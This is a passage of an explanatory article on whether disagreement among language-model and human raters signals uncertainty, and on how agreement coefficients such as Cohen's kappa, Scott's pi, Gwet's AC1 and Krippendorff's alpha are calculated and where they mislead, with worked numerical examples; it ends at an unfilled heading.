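# Disagreement among models and raters as a sign of uncertainty, and what agreement statistics measure

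## What disagreement between raters could tell us

Language models now often code survey answers, categorise documents and score the output of other models, tasks that people used to do by hand. Often several models, or a model and a person, rate the same material, and some of their labels differ. Psychologists, survey researchers and content analysts have long measured how far raters agree, and researchers who study language models have adopted their statistics, of which kappa is the best known. A newer idea is to treat an answer as uncertain when raters disagree about it, and have someone check it. Whether this works depends on why the raters disagree.

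Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, studied public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock if they accept SNAP benefits, the federal food assistance programme. A convenience store worker who opposed the rule wrote that the store already stocked more fresh food than before, but that it had other customers to serve and a fixed minimum of every product would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the main argument "small store burden", while Gemini-3.1-pro labelled it "Inventory waste". A human annotator who had not seen either label wrote "Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate".

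One of the three may be wrong. "Inventory waste" would be a mistake if the worker mentioned spoilage only in passing. A rater may also lack knowledge, such as how little shelf space a small shop has. The comment may be ambiguous, since it makes several arguments and the task asks for one. The raters may apply different standards, with GPT naming who suffers, Gemini naming the harm, and the annotator predicting what the rule will do. Or a rater might answer differently on another day. The annotator later switched to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores", but only after reading the models' labels, so the change looks more like persuasion than inconsistency. The models ran at a setting that makes their output partly random, so a second run could have produced different words.

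Researchers usually check a model against human labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the human is wrong, or that the text and the coding rule allow more than one reading, and that the labels alone cannot show which. One of their contested texts is a United Nations speech on behalf of the Maldives that describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the people and the existence of the country. Coders had to decide whether the speech framed climate change as a security threat, yes or no. The coding rule listed "existential harm or sea-level threats" as borderline but did not give a label for such cases, so coders could follow the rule and still give different answers.

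### Terms

A *rater* is any person or model that assigns a label or score, so GPT-5.4 and the human annotator are both raters of the store worker's comment. An *item* is the single thing they rate, here the comment. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) counts the instructions and the permitted answers as part of the item. This is sensible because the same text can be easy to rate under one question and nearly impossible under another.

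A *reference label* is the label a study treats as correct. Najera and colleagues labelled 150 comments themselves and scored the models against those labels. A reference label can be wrong, and it can come from a model instead of a person. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used a larger language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, to label answers as correct or incorrect.

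*Reliability* is how reproducible ratings are across raters or occasions. Classical test theory defines it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between the things measured. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) illustrate the error that lowers reliability with a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours in one interview and four in the next. *Validity* is whether ratings capture what they are meant to capture. If two raters looking for comments about waste mark every comment containing the word "waste", they will agree perfectly but miss a shopkeeper's comment that mentions only rotting lettuce. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. A team can agree perfectly because its members share a misconception (*Modernizing Ground Truth*, 2026), and oversimplified guidelines can also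 produce high agreement (*Counting on Consensus*, 2026).

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome itself, such as which way a fair coin will land. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. The distinction depends on what the analyst knows, since someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model of the situation.

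Studies of language models use working definitions of both terms. Hamidieh and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty by asking one model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning. They treat epistemic uncertainty as doubt about whether that model is the right one to trust on the question, and estimate it by comparing its answers with those of other models, then subtracting the variation among its own answers. Suppose a model names the same wrong city ten times out of ten. Its measured aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but if another model names a different city ten times out of ten, the epistemic estimate is high. Catching such consistent errors is the main reason to use a second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) distinguishes a model that is uncertain and gives varying answers from one that is certain and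 wrong. Repeating the question to the certain model will not expose its error, but asking a second model might, provided it does not make the same error.

Theorists do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, considers a case where only two candidate models remain and they are certain of opposite outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining models. Epistemic uncertainty is also commonly defined as the part that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data helps and a single observation of another kind settles the matter. Similarly, ten thousand more speeches would not reveal what the coding rule means for the Maldives speech, but the rule's author could.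 When a study computes "epistemic uncertainty" from disagreement between models, that is a choice of definition, and whether the number rises when answers are wrong has to be tested separately.

*Label variation*, a term from Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, means differences between human labels that reflect more than one defensible reading, as with the Maldives speech. *Rating noise* is variation that carries no information about the item, such as a click on the wrong button. The two are hard to tell apart even when raters give their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), four annotators read a sentence saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One said yes, one said the sentence ruled it out, and two said it left the matter open. At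 least a month later, they judged all the labels and the reasons written for them. All four rejected "yes", including the annotator who had given it. The annotator who had said "ruled out" also rejected that answer, but two of the other three found it acceptable. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error when the person who gave it withdraws it. If the other annotators had decided by vote, "ruled out" would have counted as legitimate variation.

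Chew and colleagues express the sources of difference in one equation, where an observed label is the true label plus three deviations, due to the item, the rater and the occasion. They illustrate each deviation with a claim that raters must mark true, false or unverifiable.

- Item: "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression." Careful people can defend either "false" or "unverifiable".
- Rater: vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. A rater without medical knowledge marks this false, and does so again the next time.
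- Occasion: Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. The same rater marks it true once and false later, through tiredness or distraction.

When each rater labels an item only once, a slip looks the same as a considered opinion. Guerdan and colleagues point out that forced choices can also cause disagreement. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, so two people who understand an item in exactly the same way can give different answers.

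### A number for the whole set and a number for each item

People use "agreement" for two different quantities. An agreement coefficient describes a whole set of ratings. One example is kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. An uncertainty signal gives each item its own score, and it is useful only if the doubtful items score highest. Nakamura and colleagues compute both. For each study, they report one coefficient over 100 texts. For each text, they also take the share *p* of 13 models that answered yes and calculate 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the models are unanimous, 0.36 when they split ten to three, and would be 0.5 at an even split.

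A high agreement coefficient does not guarantee that disagreement is a good sign of uncertainty. Suppose a model, M, labels 100 items, fifty yes and fifty no, and gets 20 wrong. Reviewer P makes nearly the same mistakes as M. Reviewer Q also gets 20 wrong, but on entirely different items.

| | M compared with P | M compared with Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items on which the two differ | 5 | 40 |
| M's 20 wrong labels: how many P or Q disputes | 1 | 20 |
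| M's 80 right labels: how many P or Q disputes | 4 | 20 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Share of disputed labels that M got wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Share of undisputed labels that M got wrong | 20% | 0% |

Checking the items on which M and P differ will turn up M's errors at the same rate as checking items picked at random. Checking the items on which M and Q differ will turn up every error M made, though it means reading 40 items. Most handbooks would nevertheless call the first pair's coefficient of 0.90 excellent and the second pair's 0.20 poor. M is equally accurate in both columns, and only the placement of the second rater's errors changes. The coefficient does not show whether M's own errors are among the disputed items.

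A coefficient can also hide how disagreement is spread across items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for LLM judges on these grounds, since one overall figure may reflect severe disagreement on a few items or mild disagreement on nearly all of them. Similarly, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) note in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a panel's majority vote does not guarantee a reliable verdict on any particular item, and that many methods miss items on which raters largely agree but the risk of error is high.

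### How to test a signal

To test an uncertainty signal, researchers need items with known right answers, or at least reference labels. Suppose a model and ten others answer the same ten questions. The signal for each question is the number of other models whose answer differs from the first model's.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
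| Other models that differ | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The model's answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves. As Hamidieh and colleagues note, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The three wrong answers and seven right ones here form 21 pairs. Question 1 outranks all seven right answers, question 3 outranks six, and question 9 outranks only question 10, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With ties counting half, M's disagreement with P scores exactly 0.5 and M's disagreement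 with Q scores 0.875.

Selective prediction is closer to how the signal would be used in practice. The system withholds its most uncertain answers, perhaps passing them to a person, and researchers measure accuracy on the rest. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the approach to work by Chow in 1970. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system still answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. In the example, accuracy is 70% at full coverage. Withholding question 1 raises it to 78%, and withholding questions 1 to 3 raises it to 86%. Withholding more answers lowers it, and accuracy is 50% when only questions 9 and 10 are left. This happens because nine of the ten other models made the same mistake on question 9, so that answer is scored as nearly certain.

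The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary, where lower is better. The risk here averages 0.24 over the ten possible cut-offs. Withholding answers at random would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 0.06.

How many answers to withhold depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that includes a required accuracy. At 80%, a right answer scores 0.2, a wrong answer scores −0.8 and a withheld answer scores 0. Answering all ten questions gives a total of −1.0, while withholding questions 1 to 3 gives 0.4.

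Two sets of results can have the same AUROC but different selective accuracy. If the errors fell on questions 2, 3 and 8 instead of 1, 3 and 9, the AUROC would still be 14 out of 21, but the two least disputed answers would both be right. The AUROC does not show this difference, which matters to a team that wants a small set of answers it can leave unchecked.

Both tests also depend on what counts as a correct detection. Hamidieh and colleagues ask whether disagreement between models identifies wrong answers, while Nakamura and colleagues ask whether it identifies texts that human coders disagree on. A signal could do well on one test and badly on the other. For the store worker's comment, only the second test makes much sense, because several labels are reasonable.

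Several kinds of evidence bear on whether disagreement deserves to serve as a signal, and they answer different questions:

- Algebra and probability theory: what a given amount of disagreement implies about error, under stated assumptions, and what a coefficient does with the counts that go into it.
- Experiments with known answers: whether wrong answers really attract more disagreement than right ones.
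- Studies of shared errors: how often models make the same mistake, in which case comparing them gives no warning.
- Data with many human ratings per item: whether an item has one answer or several that people will defend.
- Repeated ratings: how often raters disagree with their own earlier labels, and so how much of the disagreement between raters could be noise.
- Real review work: whether sending disputed items to a person catches enough errors to justify that person's time.

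## How kappa and related coefficients are calculated

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 public comments mention waste. They give the same answer on 90 comments and different answers on ten.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement, or percent agreement, is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items, here 0.90. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Scott objected in 1955 that it favours coding schemes with few categories. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two raters who pick labels at random will match on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. A very common label also raises the figure. If both raters say yes to 95% of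 items without reading them, they will match on 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Scott's answer was a coefficient called pi, and Cohen followed with kappa in 1960. (Francis Galton had mentioned something similar in his 1892 book on fingerprints, according to *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022).) Both coefficients have the same form:

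coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Cohen calculated chance agreement by multiplying the rates at which the two raters use each label, then adding the products. Both raters in the example say yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 25% of comments and both say no to another 25%. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

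Counting disagreements gives the same kappa. The raters would be expected to disagree on 50 comments by chance, but they disagreed on 10, so kappa is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. If they had disagreed on more than 50, kappa would be negative.

### What "chance" means

Almost every coefficient gives 0.80 for this table, because both raters split their labels evenly. The coefficients differ in an example from Artstein and Poesio, in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so observed agreement is 0.70. One coder uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times.

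| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455 | 0.45 |

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement as if each rater labelled at random but at their own label rates. Scott's pi pools the raters' rates. The coders gave 200 labels between them, 70 of which were "statement", so pi uses 35% for both. In *Inter-Rater Reliability*, Gwet (2002) interprets this pooled figure as the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives a randomly chosen item that label, and so thinks some critics misread pi when they concluded that it is valid only if the raters have the same rates. Artstein and Poesio similarly describe pi's chance agreement as that of any two coders, whereas kappa's is that of the particular two who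 produced the data. Pi therefore seems better for judging whether other people could reproduce the labels.

Kappa is never lower than pi, and the two are equal when the raters' label rates match. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject kappa partly because a systematic difference between raters can raise it.

PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, ignores how often the raters used each label. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed it in 1993 for two raters and two labels. Chance agreement is always one half, so PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is the value kappa would take, at the same observed agreement, if both raters used the two labels equally often. Xie points out in *Agree or Disagree?* that for two labels it is identical to S, a coefficient that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954.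 S treats all available labels as equally likely, so with *k* labels chance agreement is 1/*k*. Scott saw that this lets unused labels raise S. For the same ratings with 90% agreement, S is 0.80 if the coding form lists two labels and 0.89 if it lists eight more that nobody uses.

As Xie explains it, Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on some unknown share of items. For two labels, Gwet sets chance agreement at 2*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the pooled rate of one label. This can be read as the product of 4*P*(1 − *P*), which stands in for how often raters guess, and one-half, the probability that a coin-flip guess produces a match. With two labels, chance agreement is therefore at most 0.5 and shrinks as one label comes to dominate, whereas in pi it grows. It also equals 1 minus pi's chance agreement, which is why 0.455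 and 0.545 in the table add up to 1.

None of these models of chance describes how raters choose labels. People and language models read each item, so two raters tend to agree because of what it says. Kappa and pi assume a rater who ignores the items but still uses each label as often as raters who read them. PABAK's assumption that raters pick every label with equal probability is no more realistic. AC1 at least allows for raters who mostly know what they are doing, but a table of labels does not show how often anyone guessed, so AC1's substitute for that rate is also an assumption. Chance agreement is best understood as a convention for where to put zero on the coefficient's scale. Researchers who have the right answers can put zero elsewhere. For example, CAPA, a coefficient for comparing models' errors, computes chance agreement from each model's accuracy.

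### More than two raters

When there are three raters, they can partly agree on an item by splitting two to one. Fleiss (1971) therefore measured agreement on each item as the proportion of rater pairs that match. If two raters call an utterance a statement and a third calls it a request, one of the three pairs matches and the item's agreement is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average over all items. Chance agreement is calculated from the pooled label rates, as in pi. In Artstein and Poesio's example with three raters, 30% of all labels are "statement" and 70% are "request", so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

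Fleiss called his coefficient for several raters kappa, though it extends Scott's coefficient, not Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio blame this name for a lot of later confusion, since many studies that claim to extend Cohen's kappa to several raters report Fleiss' coefficient. Davies and Fleiss published a true extension of Cohen's kappa in 1982.

Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for the whole set, is closely related to an uncertainty score for each item. When Nakamura and colleagues' 13 models split ten to three on a text, 30 of the 78 pairs of models differ, a share of 0.38. They score the text as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that chose one of the two labels, which gives 0.36. Multiplying this score by 13/12 gives the share of differing pairs. Fleiss' kappa averages that share over all items and compares the average with the one expected by chance.

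### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, which Krippendorff developed for content analysis, uses the disagreement form of the formula:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the pool, whichever items they belong to. If ratings of the same item are, on average, as far apart as ratings in general, alpha is 0.

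With plain categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and alpha is almost the same as pi or Fleiss' kappa. They differ slightly because alpha never pairs a rating with itself, which matters when there are few ratings. For the 100 comments, alpha is 0.801 and pi is 0.800. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a ten-item example in which two observers agree on six items. Alpha is 0.095 in that example, and pi would be 0.048.

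Other kinds of data need other distances. On an interval scale, where the steps are equal, the distance is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. On a ratio scale, which has a true zero, Krippendorff divides the difference by the sum of the two values before squaring, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts more than one between 4 and 5. For ranks, the distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two ranks. Circular scales, such as hours of the day, have their own distance.

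Alpha can handle missing ratings because it needs only pairs of ratings of the same item. Krippendorff's main example has four observers, twelve items and five possible values, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. One item has only one rating, which can't be paired, so the calculation drops it and uses the other 40. An item with four ratings contributes more pairs than an item with three. The calculation therefore weights the pairs so that each item counts in proportion to its number of ratings. The observers agree on all but three of the remaining items. On two of these, one observer differs from the others by one step, and on the third the observers chose 1, 2, 3 and 4. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are interval scores.

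The choice of distance function can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger and rate the candidate on a four-level scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Most disagreements were one level apart, so alpha is 0.76 when the levels are treated as ranks but 0.48 when they are treated as unrelated categories. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives its distance function. Artstein and Poesio add that some tasks have no natural distance function, for example when each label is a set of things, and that several defensible choices then give different alphas for the same ratings.

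### Weighted kappa and numeric scores

Cohen's weighted kappa, published in 1968, gives partial credit. Each pair of labels gets a weight that increases with the seriousness of the disagreement. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed weight to the average weight expected if the raters labelled independently, each using every label as often as they actually did. Linear weights count the steps between two scores, and quadratic weights square that number. Researchers use the quadratic version most, according to *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012).

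Quadratic weights make kappa behave like a correlation, and a little algebra shows why. The average squared difference between two raters' scores equals the variance of A's scores, plus the variance of B's, plus the squared gap between their averages, minus twice the covariance. Covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it is zero if the raters score independently. Dividing the observed figure by the expected one and subtracting from 1 leaves:

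quadratic weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared gap between averages)

If the raters have the same average and the same variance, quadratic weighted kappa equals the Pearson correlation coefficient. If their averages differ, kappa is lower, but often only slightly. Suppose one LLM judge spreads its scores evenly over 1 to 5 on a six-point scale, and another gives every answer one point more, so they never give the same score. The correlation is 1, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80, linear weighted kappa is 0.44 and unweighted kappa is −0.19.

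Warrens compared three tables for a three-point scale that differ only in how many items both raters put in the middle category (0, 21 or 71). As that number increases, exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84% and linear weighted kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic weighted kappa stays at 0.50. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, which depends on items away from the centre, and in these tables the extra middle items shrink its numerator and denominator in equal proportion. Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single number. Quadratic weights are reasonable for learning whether raters order items alike, but they are a poor guide to whether raters would give an item the same score.

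For numeric scores, such as essay marks or ratings out of 100, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It estimates the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between ratings of the same item. This is close to the definition of reliability in classical test theory. Hayes and Krippendorff note that with two raters and interval data, Krippendorff's alpha equals the version of the intraclass correlation that Pearson and colleagues published in 1901.

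Later versions differ in whether they count a constant gap between raters as error. For the two LLM judges, a version that counts the gap gives about 0.80, and one that ignores it gives 1. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, also ignores the gap. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore consider it suitable for judging an average of several raters' scores but not for measuring whether the raters agree.

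### Where the verbal scales come from

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words, most commonly using the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and values above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch illustrated their statistical methods for studying rater agreement with data on the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, and the kappas were 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa to keep their wording consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary"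 and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this example. They gave no evidence that data above any of the cut-offs are good enough for any purpose.

Later textbooks set different boundaries. Xie compares Landis and Koch's scale with one by Altman from 1991 and one by Fleiss and colleagues from 2003. A kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on the first two scales and "poor" on the third, while 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and "very good" on Fleiss's. A statistics guide, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, reproduces two of the scales but warns that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for.

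Krippendorff's cut-offs are slightly better justified. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace 0.80 to a remark in his 1980 textbook about practice in content analysis. Researchers in that field often look for a correlation between two hand-coded variables, and Krippendorff observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.80. This practical reason applies to only one use of the data, and he added the condition that the disagreement must be random noise. In a 2004 passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he described 0.80 as "customary" and 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. Computational linguists had been applying the same cut-offs, which came from work with alpha, to kappa since the 1990s.

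Reidsma and Carletta tested whether a kappa cut-off of 0.80 makes sense for data that will train a classifier. They simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added coding errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. The cut-off was too strict when the errors were random, because the network learned well even from data with low kappa. Its real accuracy was also higher than its measured accuracy. When the errors were systematic, with the simulated coders overusing one label, the cut-off was too lenient. The network learned to overuse that label too, and scored well because the test labels contained the same mistake. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this inflated measured accuracy even at kappas above 0.80.

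Krippendorff and Hayes estimate the probability that the true alpha is below the required minimum, which depends on the research problem. For the newspaper articles, where alpha was 0.76, this probability is about 1% if the minimum is 0.70 and about 95% if it is 0.80. Researchers therefore have to state how much unreliability they can accept without undermining their conclusions, which they can avoid doing when they use a verbal label.

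### The coefficients side by side

| Coefficient | Data | Raters | What chance means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two | No correction |
| S | Categories | Two | Every available label is equally likely |
| PABAK | Two categories | Two | Both labels are equally likely |
| Scott's pi | Categories | Two | Random labels at the pooled rates |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | Random labels at each rater's own rates |
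| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Two or more | Random labels at the pooled rates |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories | Two or more | Raters guess on some items, less often when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | Random labels at each rater's own rates, with larger gaps counting more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, with gaps allowed | Two or more | Ratings paired at random from the whole pool |
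| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more | No random labelling; 0 means that items account for none of the variance |

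## What agreement coefficients capture and what they miss

Two pairs of raters can agree on the same share of items and get very different kappas. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two ways this happens, now known as the paradoxes of kappa. Each row of the table describes 100 items that raters A and B labelled yes or no.

| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
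| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The first paradox concerns prevalence, or how common a label is. The raters disagree on ten items in each of the first two rows, but in the second row each rater says yes to 90% of the items. Raters who said yes that often without looking at the items would agree on 82% of them by chance. The observed agreement of 90% is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44.

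The second paradox concerns rater bias, a difference in how often raters use each label. In the third row, A says yes to 60 items and B to 70. In the fourth, A says yes to 60 and B to only 30, so they seem to apply different standards, yet kappa is twice as high. Raters whose label rates differ that much would match less often by chance (46% of items instead of 54%), so more of their observed agreement counts as agreement beyond chance. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this holds in general, with kappa lower for raters with similar label rates when observed agreement is the same. Di Eugenio and Glass wrote in *The Kappa Statistic* (2004) that computational linguists had largely neglected both effects, although kappa was by then their standard measure.

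The last two rows differ in more than bias, however. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe two indices that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed for reporting alongside kappa. The prevalence index is the share of items that both raters label yes minus the share that both label no. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also as a share of items. With two labels, these indices and PABAK determine kappa exactly:

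kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

From the third row to the fourth, the prevalence index falls in absolute value from 0.30 to 0.10, while the bias index rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If only the prevalence index had changed, kappa would have been 0.20. So only about half of the increase from 0.13 to 0.26 comes from the raters' different standards, and the rest comes from a more even balance of yes and no.

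### Why kappa falls when a label is rare

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, explains the prevalence effect with a simple model. Suppose every item has a true label, and two raters are each right on 90% of the true yes items and 90% of the true no items. Their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, however common the yes items are. If *a* is the raters' accuracy and *P* is the prevalence of yes, Gwet's formula for kappa simplifies to:

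kappa = (2*a* − 1)² *P*(1 − *P*) / [(2*a* − 1)² *P*(1 − *P*) + *a*(1 − *a*)]

| True yes items | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The formula has the same form as the definition of reliability in classical test theory. The numerator is the variance in labels due to real differences between items, and *a*(1 − *a*) is the variance due to mistakes. At 50% prevalence these are 0.16 and 0.09. At 1% nearly all the items are alike, so the first falls to 0.006 while the second stays at 0.09. Mistakes then account for most of the variation in the labels, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

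At 1% prevalence, 100 out of 10,000 items are true yes items. Each rater finds 90 of them and wrongly says yes to 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of A's 1,080 yes labels are right, and B also says yes to only 180 of those 1,080 items. Even at this prevalence, kappa would be 0.42 if the raters wrongly said yes to 1% of the true no items instead of 10%.

### The dispute over kappa

Critics think a coefficient should not drop unless the raters get worse. In an example from Gwet, two raters classified 125 people as having a trait or not. Both raters said yes to 118 people, one rater alone said yes to five, and the other alone said yes to two. Observed agreement is 0.94, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive, since raters who agree so often ought to count as reliable.

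Gwet's alternative, AC1, is meant to remove only the matches that come from guessing. If two raters are each right on 90% of items and are wrong only when they guess, each must be guessing on 20% of items and getting half of those right. Both know the answer on 64% of items, and they match by luck on half of the remaining 36%. Removing the lucky matches leaves 82% of the items, and the share of these on which both raters know the answer is 64/82, or 0.78. Gwet defines this share as the true reliability, and it is the same at any prevalence. AC1 reaches 0.78 when yes items are very rare but is only 0.64 when they make up half the set, so prevalence affects it too, though less than it affects kappa and in the opposite direction.

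Prevalence can affect comparisons of agreement between conditions. In *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, listeners marked whether each trial contained an error. The researchers expected more errors in some conditions than in others and chose AC1 because prevalence affects it less. AC1 was a reasonable choice, but a small difference in AC1 between conditions could still come from the difference in error rates.

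Defenders of kappa reply that it really is harder to show that raters can recognise rare cases. In Gwet's example, one rater marked two people as lacking the trait and the other marked five different people. The raters may be careful and have slipped a few times, or they may say yes to almost everyone. The table fits either explanation, but the AC1 of 0.94 suggests the first. Krippendorff's alpha also falls when labels are rare, and in 2013 he published a dissent whose title refers to "so-called paradoxes".

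Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report an extreme case from their tests of LLM judges. RewardBench contains pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferred. The standard way of loading it always puts the preferred response in position A, so the reference label is always "A". Kappa was necessarily zero for every judge, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of items on which the judge chooses "A". When the researchers randomised the positions, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Good judges had therefore scored zero, but the original labels could not have shown that any judge was good, because a program that always printed "A" would have agreed with them perfectly.

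The two sides are largely answering different questions. Kappa describes how well the labels separate the items in a particular set, while PABAK and AC1 are closer to describing how often the raters make mistakes. It is therefore a mistake to use kappa to compare raters' skill across sets with different prevalence. For a team looking for a few serious cases among many ordinary ones, what kappa measures is usually more important, and an AC1 of 0.78 would be badly misleading if 92% of each rater's yes labels were wrong.

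### Comparisons with a known answer

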